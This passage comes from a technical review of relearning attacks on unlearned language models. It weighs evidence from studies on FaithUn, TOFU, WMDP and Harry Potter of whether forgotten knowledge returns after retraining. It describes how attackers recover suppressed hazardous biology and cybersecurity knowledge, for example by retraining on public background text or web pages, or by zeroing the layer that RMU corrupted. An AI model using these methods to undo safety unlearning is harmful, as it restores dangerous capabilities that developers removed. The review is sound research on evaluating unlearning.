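For TOFU, the averages alone are not enough to compute a confidence interval, because ROUGE-L varies continuously from answer to answer. The harmful-attack scores are based on 36 or 28 answers, more than on FaithUn, but those answers concern only two invented authors. If knowledge about one author happened to be easy to recover, that would affect 20 questions at once.

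The retention scores are much more exact, with a margin of three or four points either way, because the FaithUn test set has about 465 questions. That margin is small enough to leave no doubt that GA damaged Qwen.

### Scores that guessing could produce

A model that guessed afresh on every question in its FaithUn pool would rise from 0 to about 33 through regression to the mean, without recovering any facts. All seven benign scores on Llama are at or below 33.33, so they don't establish Yang and colleagues' claim that even benign retraining recovers the target knowledge "in most unlearned models". The paper's evidence at that point comes from these same Llama experiments. On Qwen, DPO's 36.36 is above a third, but it is consistent with 8 correct answers out of 22, when guessing would give about seven.

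A low score doesn't prove that no knowledge came back. RMU's benign score of 14.29 on Llama fits three correct answers out of 21, which could be recovered facts or answers that became correct by chance. The interval around the score runs from 5% to 35%, which includes the score expected from guessing on every question.

The number of changed answers would help distinguish recovery from chance. A model that drops its wrong answer has two options left, one of them correct, so a random change will be right about half the time. If RMU's model changed six of its 21 answers and got three right, chance would explain the result. If it changed only three answers and got all three right, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in eight. The same pattern across several methods would be good evidence of recovery. Yang and colleagues report how many answers were right after retraining,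 but not how many had changed.

GA's benign score on Qwen, 14 of 22 questions, is unlikely to come from guessing. A model guessing independently on each question would get 14 or more right only three or four times in a thousand. This is the only case in which harmless data raised a FaithUn score far above the guessing level. However, the model's retention score of 36.21 shows that before the attack it was close to guessing on celebrity questions in general. The Alpaca training may therefore have repaired a general problem with answering such questions, as well as or instead of releasing the forgotten facts. Measuring retention again after the attack would show how much of the improvement was general.

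### The effect of reporting the highest score

The published scores are based on maxima, so a model that has recovered nothing and is only guessing will tend to score above 33%. The excess grows with the number of independent attempts. On 19 questions, guessing averages 33% for a single attempt, 42% for the best of three, and 50% for the best of ten. Averaging over the three runs doesn't remove the excess, since each run contributes its own maximum. A model changes little from one step to the next, so its scores at successive steps are far from independent, and there are effectively far fewer independent attempts than measurements. Three learning rates may amount to roughly three attempts, which would make 42% a more realistic figure for pure guessing than 33%.

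This also makes several of the harmful-attack scores weaker evidence of recovery. At p = 0.1, DPO and NPO on Llama and GD, NPO and KLUE on Qwen score below 42, and RMU on Qwen scores 42. Any of these models may have recovered some facts, but guessing could have produced a score as high.

After the benign attack, the Llama models unlearned with GA, DPO and RMU all scored between 14 and 17. A model that guessed afresh on every question would probably have scored well above 15 at its best point during retraining, so these models must have kept most of their wrong answers throughout. For these three methods, the benign attack as run seems to have left the unlearning largely in place.

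The strongest harmful scores hold up against all of these objections. A guessing model would get 13 out of 19, GA's score on Llama, about twice in a thousand attempts, or about 2% of the time if it had ten independent chances. To produce the published average of 68.42, it would have to do this over three runs. Even on the extreme assumption that a model changed every wrong answer at random, it would average only 50. GA, RMU and KLUE exceed 50 on Llama at both attack shares, and GD does so at p = 0.3. On Qwen, GA exceeds it at both shares and DPO at p = 0.3. TOFU has no answer options to guess from, and its results for DPO and RMU are stronger still.

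Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the individual scores. Every method went through the same protocol, so guessing and taking the maximum push all the scores in the same direction. These effects can't explain why GA reached 68 on Llama while NPO stayed at 18. The consistent rise from p = 0.1 to p = 0.3 is also stronger evidence than any single row. Fewer questions are scored at p = 0.3, which raises the maximum slightly, but a guessing model would gain only one or two points from this, and most of the FaithUn scores rose by more than five.

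### When low recovery means a broken model

Guessing and reporting maximum scores make recovery look larger than it was. Collapse makes a model look resistant to recovery, because a model that has lost the ability to answer questions will also fail on the forgotten ones after retraining.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found several cases of this. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, using the WMDP data on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They then attacked 11 of the resulting models in the same way, training each for five passes on 50 documents from the forget set at a learning rate of 1e-5. The original model scored 69.8% on the biology questions and 65.7% on general-knowledge questions from MMLU. Guessing would give 25% on both.

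| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | General knowledge, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 64.7 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9 | 68.7 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 69.8 | 64.1 |
| RSV | 70.5 | 70.5 | 65.7 |
| GA | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.8 |
| GD | 24.7 | 27.2 | 24.0 |

By the first column alone, GA and Adaptive-RMU (a variant of RMU) had forgotten about equally well. Retraining returned Adaptive-RMU almost to its original score and did not change GA's. But GA had also reduced general knowledge to about the guessing level, as had GD, so neither model could answer much of anything. GA's biology scores alone therefore don't show that it is the more robust method.

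RSV, which like RMU works on a model's activations, gained nothing for the opposite reason. It had left the model unchanged, so there was nothing to recover. DPO gained less than six points, but only because it had removed so little, and retraining returned it to its original score. A small gain can therefore come from a model that lost the knowledge, one that lost nearly everything, or one that lost nothing. Yang and colleagues rule out the last possibility by unlearning every model to a threshold.

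Ataee and Triantafillou also looked for signs of collapse in the weights. Their measure, called CoFi, first estimates how sensitive the model is to each weight $\theta_i$ on a collection of texts $C$:

$$\hat F_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

where $L(x)$ is the model's prediction error on text $x$. They then calculate how far the whole pattern of sensitivities shifted during unlearning, as a percentage of its original size. They do this separately for the forget set, for related text that the model should keep, and for ordinary Wikipedia text.

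RMU shifted the pattern by 7.05% on the forget set and 0.24% on Wikipedia. GA shifted it by 4.17% and 15.26%, so it changed the model more on ordinary text than on the text it was supposed to forget. Ataee and Triantafillou call an update "globally destructive" when the shift on Wikipedia exceeds 1% and is at least three-quarters as large as the larger of the other two shifts. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, the three attacked models with globally destructive updates recovered between 0 and 1.2 percentage points, while RMU recovered 27 and Adaptive-RMU recovered 30.

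Among the 11 attacked models, those with larger shifts on the forget set tended to recover more knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.65). This is partly expected because the three models that unlearning had barely changed had nothing to recover. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a large shift doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. For detecting collapse, accuracy on general questions gives much the same results and is far easier to measure.

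Sampling error is small in these experiments. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions and 1,987 cybersecurity questions, so a biology score near 70% has a margin of about 2.5 points either way, compared with about 20 points on FaithUn. The weakness is the attack, which used a single learning rate and a fixed amount of training. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and some of the collapsed models might recover with more training. One recovered even under the standard attack. GA had reduced Zephyr-7B to 26.3% on general knowledge, but retraining restored 16.5 points of its accuracy on the forgotten subjects. After GD did similar damage to the same model, retraining restored almost nothing.

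In *Erase or Hide?*, the unlearned models' utility scores on FaithUn stay within about six points of the original models', so all of them could still answer general questions. Collapse on that scale therefore doesn't explain their low scores. NPO on Llama, the most resistant of the existing methods, had a retention score of 77.59 and a slightly higher utility score than the original model.

Milder damage may still explain some of the apparent resistance to recovery. On TOFU, models unlearned with DPO and RMU kept almost all of their knowledge of the other invented authors and recovered almost everything they had forgotten. Models unlearned with GA, GD and KLUE lost between four and seven points of retention and recovered much less. Not every result fits this pattern. The SSIUU model recovered the least on TOFU with a retention score of 92.74, and on FaithUn, GA damaged Llama more than any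 other method did, but the model still recovered more than it did with most other methods.

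## Does recovery prove that the knowledge was still there?

When forgotten answers return after a harmful attack, the obvious explanation is that the knowledge never left the model's weights. But retraining also teaches, and a model can get better at answering questions for reasons that have nothing to do with what it used to know. An argument from recovery to hidden knowledge has to exclude those reasons, which takes three premises:

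1. The retraining data don't contain the tested answers.
2. The model couldn't work out the tested answers from the retraining data.
3. A model that never knew the facts wouldn't gain as much from the same retraining.

If all three hold, the answers must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

Some recent tests include the tested answers in the retraining data. *BLADE* (2026) retrains its unlearned models on the forget set itself and then measures how much they have recovered. A model that had lost every fact could also appear to recover on this test by learning the answers again. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also retrains on the forget set, but it gives the same retraining to a comparison model that was originally trained without that set. None of the unlearned models resisted relearning as well as the comparison model did, which suggests that they retained some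 of the original knowledge.

Retraining data can hint at answers even when the answers themselves are left out. Suppose a model has forgotten that Ilse Varga was born in Bergen, and the retraining data include a question about her memoir of a Bergen childhood. The model could guess her birthplace from that question, even though it doesn't mention her birth. Even without hints, retraining might teach a model to choose one of the options instead of refusing, or to write sentences that resemble the reference answers. Either change would raise the score of a model that had never learned about Varga, so the tester needs to know how much retraining would raise such a model's score.

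### Facts that give no help with one another

Deeb and Roger worked out the most careful version of this argument in October 2024. They begin by making their definition of removal exact: the unlearned weights must not depend on what the right answer was. Suppose a model has to forget that the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed the fact, nobody could tell from the weights whether the answer was 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

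$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the model's weights after the original training, and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning. The letter $I$ stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps in predicting another. When it is zero, a person who could inspect every weight would guess the answer no better than a person who couldn't.

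The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge rules out that the WHO is a million years old, and unlearning one fact shouldn't have to remove that knowledge. But general knowledge doesn't help anyone tell whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949.

Measuring mutual information directly would require training many models on different versions of the facts, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They unlearn a set of independent facts that the model had learned and randomly split it into T, for retraining, and V, for testing. The attacker gets the unlearned model and T and tries to recover V. If unlearning has given the model a general tendency to suppress this sort of fact, training it to answer T should weaken that tendency for V as well. Because the facts in T give no information about those in V, the attacker can retrain on hundreds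 of them without teaching the model the answers in V.

They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Typical fact | Why the facts should be independent | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | The events are separate events of the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | The moving coil of a dynamometer wattmeter should have a high resistance | T and V come from different groups of subjects | Pretraining |
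| WMDP-Deduped | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts the system calls a process can make | Filtering removed overlapping questions | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | The names and years are random | Fine-tuning |

WMDP needed the most work because some of its questions overlap. For example, two questions in the original benchmark ask, in different words, what "grunts" are in Covenant, a piece of hacking software, so retraining on one would teach the answer to the other. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates and questions built on a shared template, which cut 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. They divided these into five parts of 157, using four (628 questions) as T and one as V. The other datasets have the same sizes.

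Most experiments used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and three unlearning methods: GD, RMU, and RIA ("random incorrect answer"), which trains the model on every wrong option for each question. The researchers used plain sentences to unlearn the facts and four-option questions to retrain and test the model, so a method couldn't succeed just by disrupting one question format. They also limited unlearning so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

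Like Yang and colleagues, they report the best result from several learning rates and stages of retraining. But each run has 157 test questions instead of about 20, and they average over two choices of V. They estimate a margin of error of at most about 5.5 percentage points, so lucky guesses affect the results far less.

### The recovery rate

Deeb and Roger summarise each result as a recovery rate:

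$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

Suppose the original model answers 70% of the V questions before retraining and 80% afterwards, because practice on T has made it better at this kind of question. The unlearned model reaches 72% after the same retraining, so its recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. Recovery would look complete if 72% were compared with the original model's 70%, but the 80% figure accounts for how much retraining helps a model that has forgotten nothing.

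With four options, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still get about 25% right by guessing, so its recovery rate in this example would be 25/80, or 31%, rather than zero. To remove the effect of guessing, one can subtract 25 points from both accuracies, which changes the example's recovery rate from 90% to 47/55, or 85%.

For the three datasets of pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even allowing for guessing, the models had kept most of what they appeared to have lost. To test whether unlearning failed only because it also had to protect other knowledge, Deeb and Roger made RMU progressively stronger on the Years questions. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy to 25% on the knowledge the model should have kept, retraining brought back a large share of the forgotten dates.

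For the birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but GD and RIA were below 35%. Since the original model can't score more than 100%, a rate below 35% means that the unlearned model answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its highest accuracy was 31.2%. Guessing gives 25%, and the best of several attempts at 157 questions can easily reach 30% by luck. The models unlearned with GD and RIA were therefore not much better than a model that had never known the facts.

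Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse, but they tested only one dataset of facts taught by fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found broadly similar results on TOFU, which also consists of such facts. Models unlearned with RMU recovered nearly everything, while those unlearned with GD recovered much less.

An earlier version of the birthdays experiment shows how sensitive such a test can be to the dataset. In that version, a few names mistakenly appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining did recover the information after unlearning. After a peer reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them without changing the attack or the unlearning methods, and most of the recovery disappeared for GD and RIA.

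The never-trained comparison exists only for the birthdays. Nobody has a copy of Llama 3 trained without the dates of 628 historical events and the 157 tested ones, so for pretrained facts the argument relies on how the datasets were built. That seems enough here, because learning when Pac-Man came out helps very little in dating a Spanish king's accession, and a small hint or some practice with the format couldn't bring a model within 12% of the original's accuracy.

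### A case in which the knowledge was certainly hidden

A low recovery rate could also mean that retraining on T is a poor way to recover hidden knowledge. To check, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still held the knowledge. They froze the second half of its layers, so that only the first half could store new facts, and trained it on random birthdays until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze the first half and used GD on the second half. Unlearning couldn't change the layers that held the birthdays, so it could only stop the later layers from using them.

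Deeb and Roger also made the hiding selective, because a model that withholds all birthdays might start giving them all again after being trained to give only some. They used other random birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to withhold some people's birth years while still giving others'. After unlearning, it scored 35% on the forget set and 82% on the retain set. Retraining on T quickly raised the forget-set score to 83%.

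So the attack can recover hidden fine-tuned birthdays, even when the hiding is selective. This makes it more likely that GD and RIA removed much of the information in the ordinary birthdays experiment. But the evidence is limited because the hiding was artificial, and Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result applies to hiding that arises on its own.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* still uses this attack on the Years questions and on WMDP in 2026.

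### A missing book title and a missing name

Hu and colleagues made a similar argument a few months before Deeb and Roger, using answers that are very hard to guess instead of large sets of independent facts. In their TOFU experiment, they fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on the invented authors, then used GA to make it forget the 200 question-answer pairs about ten of them. They retrained it on pairs that mentioned only one book by each author, then asked it for the others. They counted the attack as successful if the reply contained a withheld title, such as *Le Petit Sultan*.

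In their second experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels, questions about them and fan discussions. To make it forget, they then trained it on the same text with alternative wording in place of what it would normally predict. For the attack, they deleted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from one book and retrained the model on the rest. They tested it with ten questions whose answer is Hermione Granger. When asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily", but after 400 steps of retraining it answered "Hermione Granger".

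In both experiments, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after longer unlearning. Longer unlearning may have removed more of the knowledge, but it may also have damaged the model's ability to answer. After 30 steps of GA, the TOFU model was already following its made-up title with repeated fragments such as "His name. Yes. Yes."

More retraining didn't always help either. On TOFU, success fell after about 40 steps. For the writer of *Le Petit Sultan*, the model gave a nonsense title after 15 steps, the correct title after 30, and *Promise by the River Algiers* after 48. It had apparently begun to imitate *Promise by the Seine*, the one title in its retraining data. The Harry Potter model named Dolores Umbridge instead of Hermione after 1,600 steps. A tester who checked only at the end of a long retraining run would have missed both recoveries.

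Hu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the titles from the TOFU retraining data alone. They trained the original Phi-1.5, which had never seen the invented authors, on those data. It produced none of the withheld titles after 30, 48 or 60 steps, while the unlearned model succeeded 40%, 30% and 20% of the time. With only ten authors these percentages are imprecise, but a model is unlikely to guess an exact title by luck, so even a few matches are strong evidence that the unlearned model had kept some of the knowledge. In another case, the unlearned model, after retraining, gave *The Whispering Heart* when the forgotten title was *The Whisper of Hearts*. They counted this as a failure, although a model that had lost the title entirely would be unlikely to come so close.

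They report no such comparison for the Hermione test, and a fair one is hard to imagine. Llama-2 almost certainly learned about Hermione in pretraining, before the fine-tuning on the novels, so the ordinary model can't serve as a control that lacks this knowledge. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the comparison, because nobody could work out the name "Hermione Granger" from a novel with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. The model must have had the name already, from pretraining or fine-tuning.

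### Comparison with a model that never knew

The best comparison is with a model trained on everything except the forget set and then attacked in the same way. Both models have the same general knowledge and familiarity with the question format, so any difference in how much they gain from the attack should reflect knowledge that unlearning failed to remove.

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, made this comparison for small image generators. They trained one generator on MNIST (handwritten digits) and made it forget the digit 1, and trained another on CelebA (celebrity photographs) and made it forget male faces. For each dataset, they also trained a control from scratch without the unwanted images. Then they retrained every model for 50 steps on 20 of those images and used a classifier to measure the share of 128 newly generated images that belonged to the forgotten class.

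Their score is the change in the unlearned model's share divided by the change in the control's:

$$\Delta = \frac{\left|p^{(50)} - p^{(0)}\right|}{\left|p_{c}^{(50)} - p_{c}^{(0)}\right|},$$

where $p^{(t)}$ is the unlearned model's share after $t$ steps of retraining and $p_c^{(t)}$ is the control's. Suppose the share of male faces rises from 1% to 31% in an unlearned model and from 1% to 21% in the control. The score is 30/20, or 1.5. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model picked up the forgotten class at the same rate as a model that had never seen it.

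This attack trains the model on the same class it tests, so some of the improvement is new learning, which the control measures. On CelebA, all four unlearning methods scored between 1.33 and 1.53, which suggests the models still contained information about male faces. On MNIST, the six methods scored between 0 and 0.32, so the unlearned models improved on the digit 1 much more slowly than the control did.

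The MNIST result doesn't establish that the digit was removed, although Mandal and Gottwald interpret it as successful unlearning. Two of the six methods, GA (which scored 0) and a method that alternates GA with ordinary training on the retain set (0.32), wrecked the generator, which is a simpler explanation for their scores. The other four preserved image quality and scored between 0.26 and 0.29. But a model from which training had removed every trace of the digit should relearn it about as fast as the control, for a score near 1. Scores around 0.3 suggest that unlearning left something the control doesn't have, perhaps a lasting obstacle to producing 1s. By Deeb and Roger's definition, such a trace would count as information about what the model had forgotten.

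Each of these scores comes from a single attack, so small differences between them mean little. But the contrast between the datasets is large and appears with every method. Without the controls, we couldn't tell whether 20 images had restored the forgotten class or taught it from scratch.

Controls of this kind are rare because they are expensive. Mandal and Gottwald left their largest generator, trained on ImageNet photographs, out of the relearning test because training a control would have cost too much. Cost is also an obstacle to building controls for any fact that a large language model learned in pretraining.

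### Do Yang and colleagues' attacks meet the premises?

The harmful attack in *Erase or Hide?* retrains the unlearned model on separate private data that excludes the tested answers. Yang and colleagues treat this separation as enough to conclude that, if the knowledge resurfaces, unlearning hadn't adequately removed it. They report no test of whether the facts are independent and no attack on a model that never knew them.

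On FaithUn, hints from the retraining data are a small problem, because a few facts about some people can hardly teach the model other people's mothers and birthplaces. The answer options are a larger problem, because some make the correct answer guessable. A model that never learned the name of Hillary Clinton's father could still pick Hugh E. Rodham if it knew that her maiden name was Rodham. If unlearning had only disrupted that inference, retraining might restore the correct answer without recovering the fact.

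A never-trained model might therefore do somewhat better than guessing on FaithUn. Building one would be too expensive, because it would require pretraining Llama without these facts about some of the world's most famous people. But a tester could remove the questions whose answers a surname gives away, or ask them without answer options.

TOFU has the opposite problem. Its facts are invented, so the model can't know them from elsewhere, but all 40 questions are about two authors. A retraining answer that names an author's home town or usual genre may help the model answer several of the held-out questions. TOFU's style also affects ROUGE-L scores.

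Yang and colleagues did not include a control model fine-tuned only on the other 198 authors. Adding one would have taken little extra work, because they already fine-tune Llama on TOFU before unlearning. Retraining the control on the same four or 12 pairs would have shown how much of the apparent recovery came from hints and style.

Comparisons between methods can partly substitute, because every unlearned model got the same kind of retraining. DPO and RMU ended near 88 at p = 0.1, while GD reached 45 and SSIUU only 32. If training on four pairs could teach a model nearly everything about two authors, it should have taught the GD and SSIUU models too. Most of what the DPO and RMU models recovered must therefore have come from their weights. These comparisons can't show whether GD's 45 reflects recovered facts, hints or style. SSIUU's 32 also can't stand in for the score of a never-trained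 model, because an unlearned model may learn more slowly than one that never saw the data, as the MNIST generators show.

Even if all three premises held, they would not fully establish shallow unlearning as Yang and colleagues describe it, in which the neurons that support the answer stay intact while other neurons suppress it. Recovery shows that the weights still carry information about the answer, but not in what form. Suppose unlearning had destroyed the link between the WHO and 1948 but also trained the model to avoid 1948 whenever the question came up. The avoidance would itself carry information about the answer, and retraining that reversed it could bring 1948 back. Distinguishing this case from suppression of intact knowledge requires looking inside the model.

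### Why a failed attack doesn't prove removal

High accuracy after an attack forces a conclusion about the weights in a way that low accuracy doesn't. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes the difference exact. For a question with four equally likely answers, an attack that is right with probability $p$ requires at least

$$2 - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2 3$$

bits of information about the answer, where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Knowing the answer for certain takes two bits. At 70% accuracy, the minimum is about 0.64 bits, and if the retraining data contain no information about the answer, all of it must come from the unlearned model. At 25% accuracy, the minimum is zero. But this is only a minimum: the weights may contain the full two bits in a form that the attack couldn't use.

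Deeb and Roger build this into their definition of a good unlearning method, which is the one that minimises

$$\max_{\text{Attack}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U(\theta))\big)\right],$$

the average accuracy on the held-out facts under the most effective attack anyone could devise. Any particular attack shows only that the maximum is at least as high as the accuracy it achieves. They give an example of hidden knowledge that their own attack would probably miss. If a model hid each fact in a separate part of the network, such as a different layer, training it to give the facts in T might do nothing to release those in V.

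A tester who looks only at a model's written answers can also miss a recovery. Hu and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B and then retrained it on general texts about topics in the WMDP questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%. When the model wrote its own answers, its average score from GPT-4 on a ten-point scale rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, far below the original 5.92, and most of its replies still repeated a single token.

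The knowledge needed for those answers was largely still there. RMU had corrupted one layer, so Hu and colleagues set that layer's weights to zero and repeated the retraining. The score for written answers rose to 4.84. This attack requires knowing which layer RMU changed. After it, the model scored 40% on the multiple-choice questions, lower than after ordinary retraining, so neither attack alone revealed everything the model could still do.

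The choice of retraining text can matter just as much. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model unlearned with 50 steps of GA on TOFU recovered none of the forgotten keywords after many steps of training on text about the same topic, but a few updates on text with similar sentence structure brought them back.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a result we would expect if the knowledge had been removed. When an attacker retrained the paper's unlearned model on part of the forget set, the model recovered little beyond the facts in that part. This is better evidence of removal than a low score before retraining, but it could also mean that the model hides each fact separately, or that recovering the other facts takes a different learning rate or different retraining text. The case for removal would be stronger if several dissimilar attacks failed and the model relearned the facts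 about as fast as a model that had never known them.

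## Why can harmless training data bring forgotten answers back?

Researchers call retraining data "benign" when they contain none of the forgotten answers, but such data vary widely. Hu and colleagues used public text about the forgotten subject, other experimenters use the retain set, and Yang and colleagues used Alpaca's general instructions. The conclusions we can draw from recovery depend on which of these the experimenter chose.

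Anyone can use a search engine to find public text on a related subject. If training on that text restores the answers, an attacker doesn't need any of the forgotten documents. But related text can also hint at the answers.

The retain set excludes the forgotten facts by design, though it often closely resembles the forget set in style. If training on the retain set can bring those facts back, a developer could undo unlearning just by continuing to train the model on approved material.

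Unrelated data, such as Alpaca or random web pages, give the model the least help in recovering forgotten answers. A large recovery after training on such data would therefore be strong evidence that the answers were still in the weights and that almost any further training could bring them back. A small recovery is less informative, because the training may not have affected whatever suppresses the answers.

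### Public text about the forgotten subject

Hu and colleagues tested public text on the hazardous topics in WMDP. They picked 15 questions that the unlearned model could no longer answer, found public articles on those topics, and had GPT write paragraphs of general background, making sure that none directly answered a test question. The test used 70 WMDP questions with the answer options removed, so the model had to write its own answers. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10.

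The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Unlearning cut the average to 1.67 with GA, 1.09 with GD and 1 with NPO, and retraining on the background paragraphs raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2 in all three cases. Unlearning in these models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Changing all the weights during unlearning didn't prevent recovery either. One GA model changed this way went from 1.27 to 6.2 after retraining.

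Some of this gain may come from repairing the model's ability to write. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), including all four researchers from the earlier study, later used the original Zephyr to measure the perplexity of its unlearned versions' answers, which is higher when the text is less probable under the original model. The original's own answers to WMDP questions scored 1.5, while a GA model's scored 229. The GA model scored 108 even on questions about other subjects, so it was writing badly in general. Almost any sensible text might help such a model form sentences again, and GPT-4 could give a fluent answer a few points even if it was wrong. The earlier study shows that public text is enough to make these models useful again on WMDP questions, but it is weaker evidence about how much knowledge unlearning had left in place.

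A second experiment avoids most of this problem by testing exact wording. Hu and colleagues trained a chat version of Llama-2-7B until it had memorised an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then made it forget the excerpt. They retrained it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that GPT-4 had written, with no text from the excerpt. When they gave it the first halves of 15 passages, its continuations matched the book much more closely than before retraining, and some reproduced the book word for word, which the facts alone could not have taught it to do.

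Hu and colleagues then tested a much simpler case to see what makes retraining data effective. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on lists of common English names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", and unlearned lists of male names until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" in all 100 tests after 17 retraining steps. When it had appeared three times, the model did so in 23 tests, and when it had appeared only once, in none. The retraining was of the same kind each time, so the retraining lists can't have taught the model to write "Mark".

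They also tried other retraining texts:

| Retraining text | Tests in which the pair returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English female names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that related text works better, though even gibberish has some effect. But the results in the table could also mean that what the retraining text looks like matters as much as what it is about. The Japanese text contained the name that should have prompted "Mark", yet it worked no better than gibberish. The female names included neither half of the pair, but they were English names like the forgotten ones, and they worked twice as well.

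### Retain-set data and ordinary web pages

The clearest result with retain-set data comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget individual training images, which lowered accuracy on those images to about 50%. Training on the retain set alone brought it back to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at about 50% after the same training, so a general improvement in labeling unseen images doesn't explain the recovery. The unlearned classifiers had kept something specific to the forgotten images.

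For language models, Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used OpenWebText, a large collection of ordinary web pages. They tested Zephyr-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B with two unlearning methods: RMU and LLMU. Their version of LLMU combines GA with a term that keeps the model's predictions on retain-set text close to the original model's. The figures are accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, in per cent:

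| Model and method | Biology, original | Unlearned | After web text | Cybersecurity, original | Unlearned | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 66.2 | 42.0 | 14.3 | 41.8 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 | 42.0 | 10.6 | 41.1 |
| Llama, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 72.7 | 46.6 | 1.0 | 47.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 | 46.6 | 6.0 | 46.8 |

Every model returned to within a point of its original score or slightly above it. These results come from 1,000 steps of training, but Doshi and Stickland say 100 steps were usually enough for full recovery. Rewording the biology questions, translating them or putting solved examples before them had raised accuracy to at most 37.4%.

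The unlearned scores are below the 25% that guessing would give because the models often failed to answer. When Zephyr answered a biology question after LLMU, it was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the original model, so LLMU had mostly stopped it from answering. RMU had a deeper effect, since Zephyr was right on only 39.1% of the questions it answered, but training on web text reversed that too.

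Retraining may have restored the models' willingness to answer. But a willing model without the knowledge would score only about 25% by guessing, far below the biology scores of 66% to 73%. OpenWebText probably includes some pages on biology and computing, so it isn't strictly unrelated to the tested subjects. Still, 100 steps on a random sample of web pages could hardly teach a model two specialist subjects, so nearly all of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights.

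### Does a closer subject bring back more?

If random web pages can restore everything, the subject of the retraining data may not matter. Hu, Kale and colleagues tested this in June 2025 with BLUR, a benchmark that sorts retraining data into three levels of relevance. They applied it to three sets of questions: Harry Potter trivia, WMDP, and RWKU, which covers 200 famous people.

For Harry Potter, the closest text describes the character, and the middle level covers wizards and magic. For WMDP, the closest text is the background material from the earlier study, and the middle level is college biology. For the famous people, the closest text covers films and celebrities, and the middle level covers car brands. The lowest level is always 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", a mock-Latin filler text.

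Each score below is the ROUGE-L recall of the model's answers against the original model's, from 0 to 100. The unlearning method SCRUB alternately pushes the model away from its original predictions on the forget set and pulls it towards them on the retain set.

| Questions and method | Unlearned | Closest text | Middle level | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, GA | 29.1 | 49.1 | 34.8 | 29.2 |
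| Harry Potter, NPO | 28.0 | 49.2 | 33.4 | 28.6 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 18.3 | 42.2 | 37.0 | 30.0 |
| WMDP, GA | 12.2 | 31.0 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| WMDP, NPO | 8.0 | 26.1 | 16.9 | 14.6 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 21.2 | 28.3 | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| Famous people, GA | 18.3 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 15.8 |
| Famous people, NPO | 10.9 | 24.7 | 25.9 | 9.6 |
| Famous people, SCRUB | 30.1 | 32.6 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

The closest text gave the highest score in eight of the nine rows, and Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that the amount recovered seems to depend on how relevant the text is. The rows for famous people fit this poorly, since text about car brands restored almost as much as text about celebrities under GA and slightly more under NPO. Filler lowered all three scores, although the researchers write that retraining improved the score for every dataset and method.

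Some of the large gains on Harry Potter may also come from new learning rather than recovered knowledge. Hu, Kale and colleagues say that their closest texts contain no answers to the test questions, but the Harry Potter text gives his date of birth, and one of the questions asks for his birthday.

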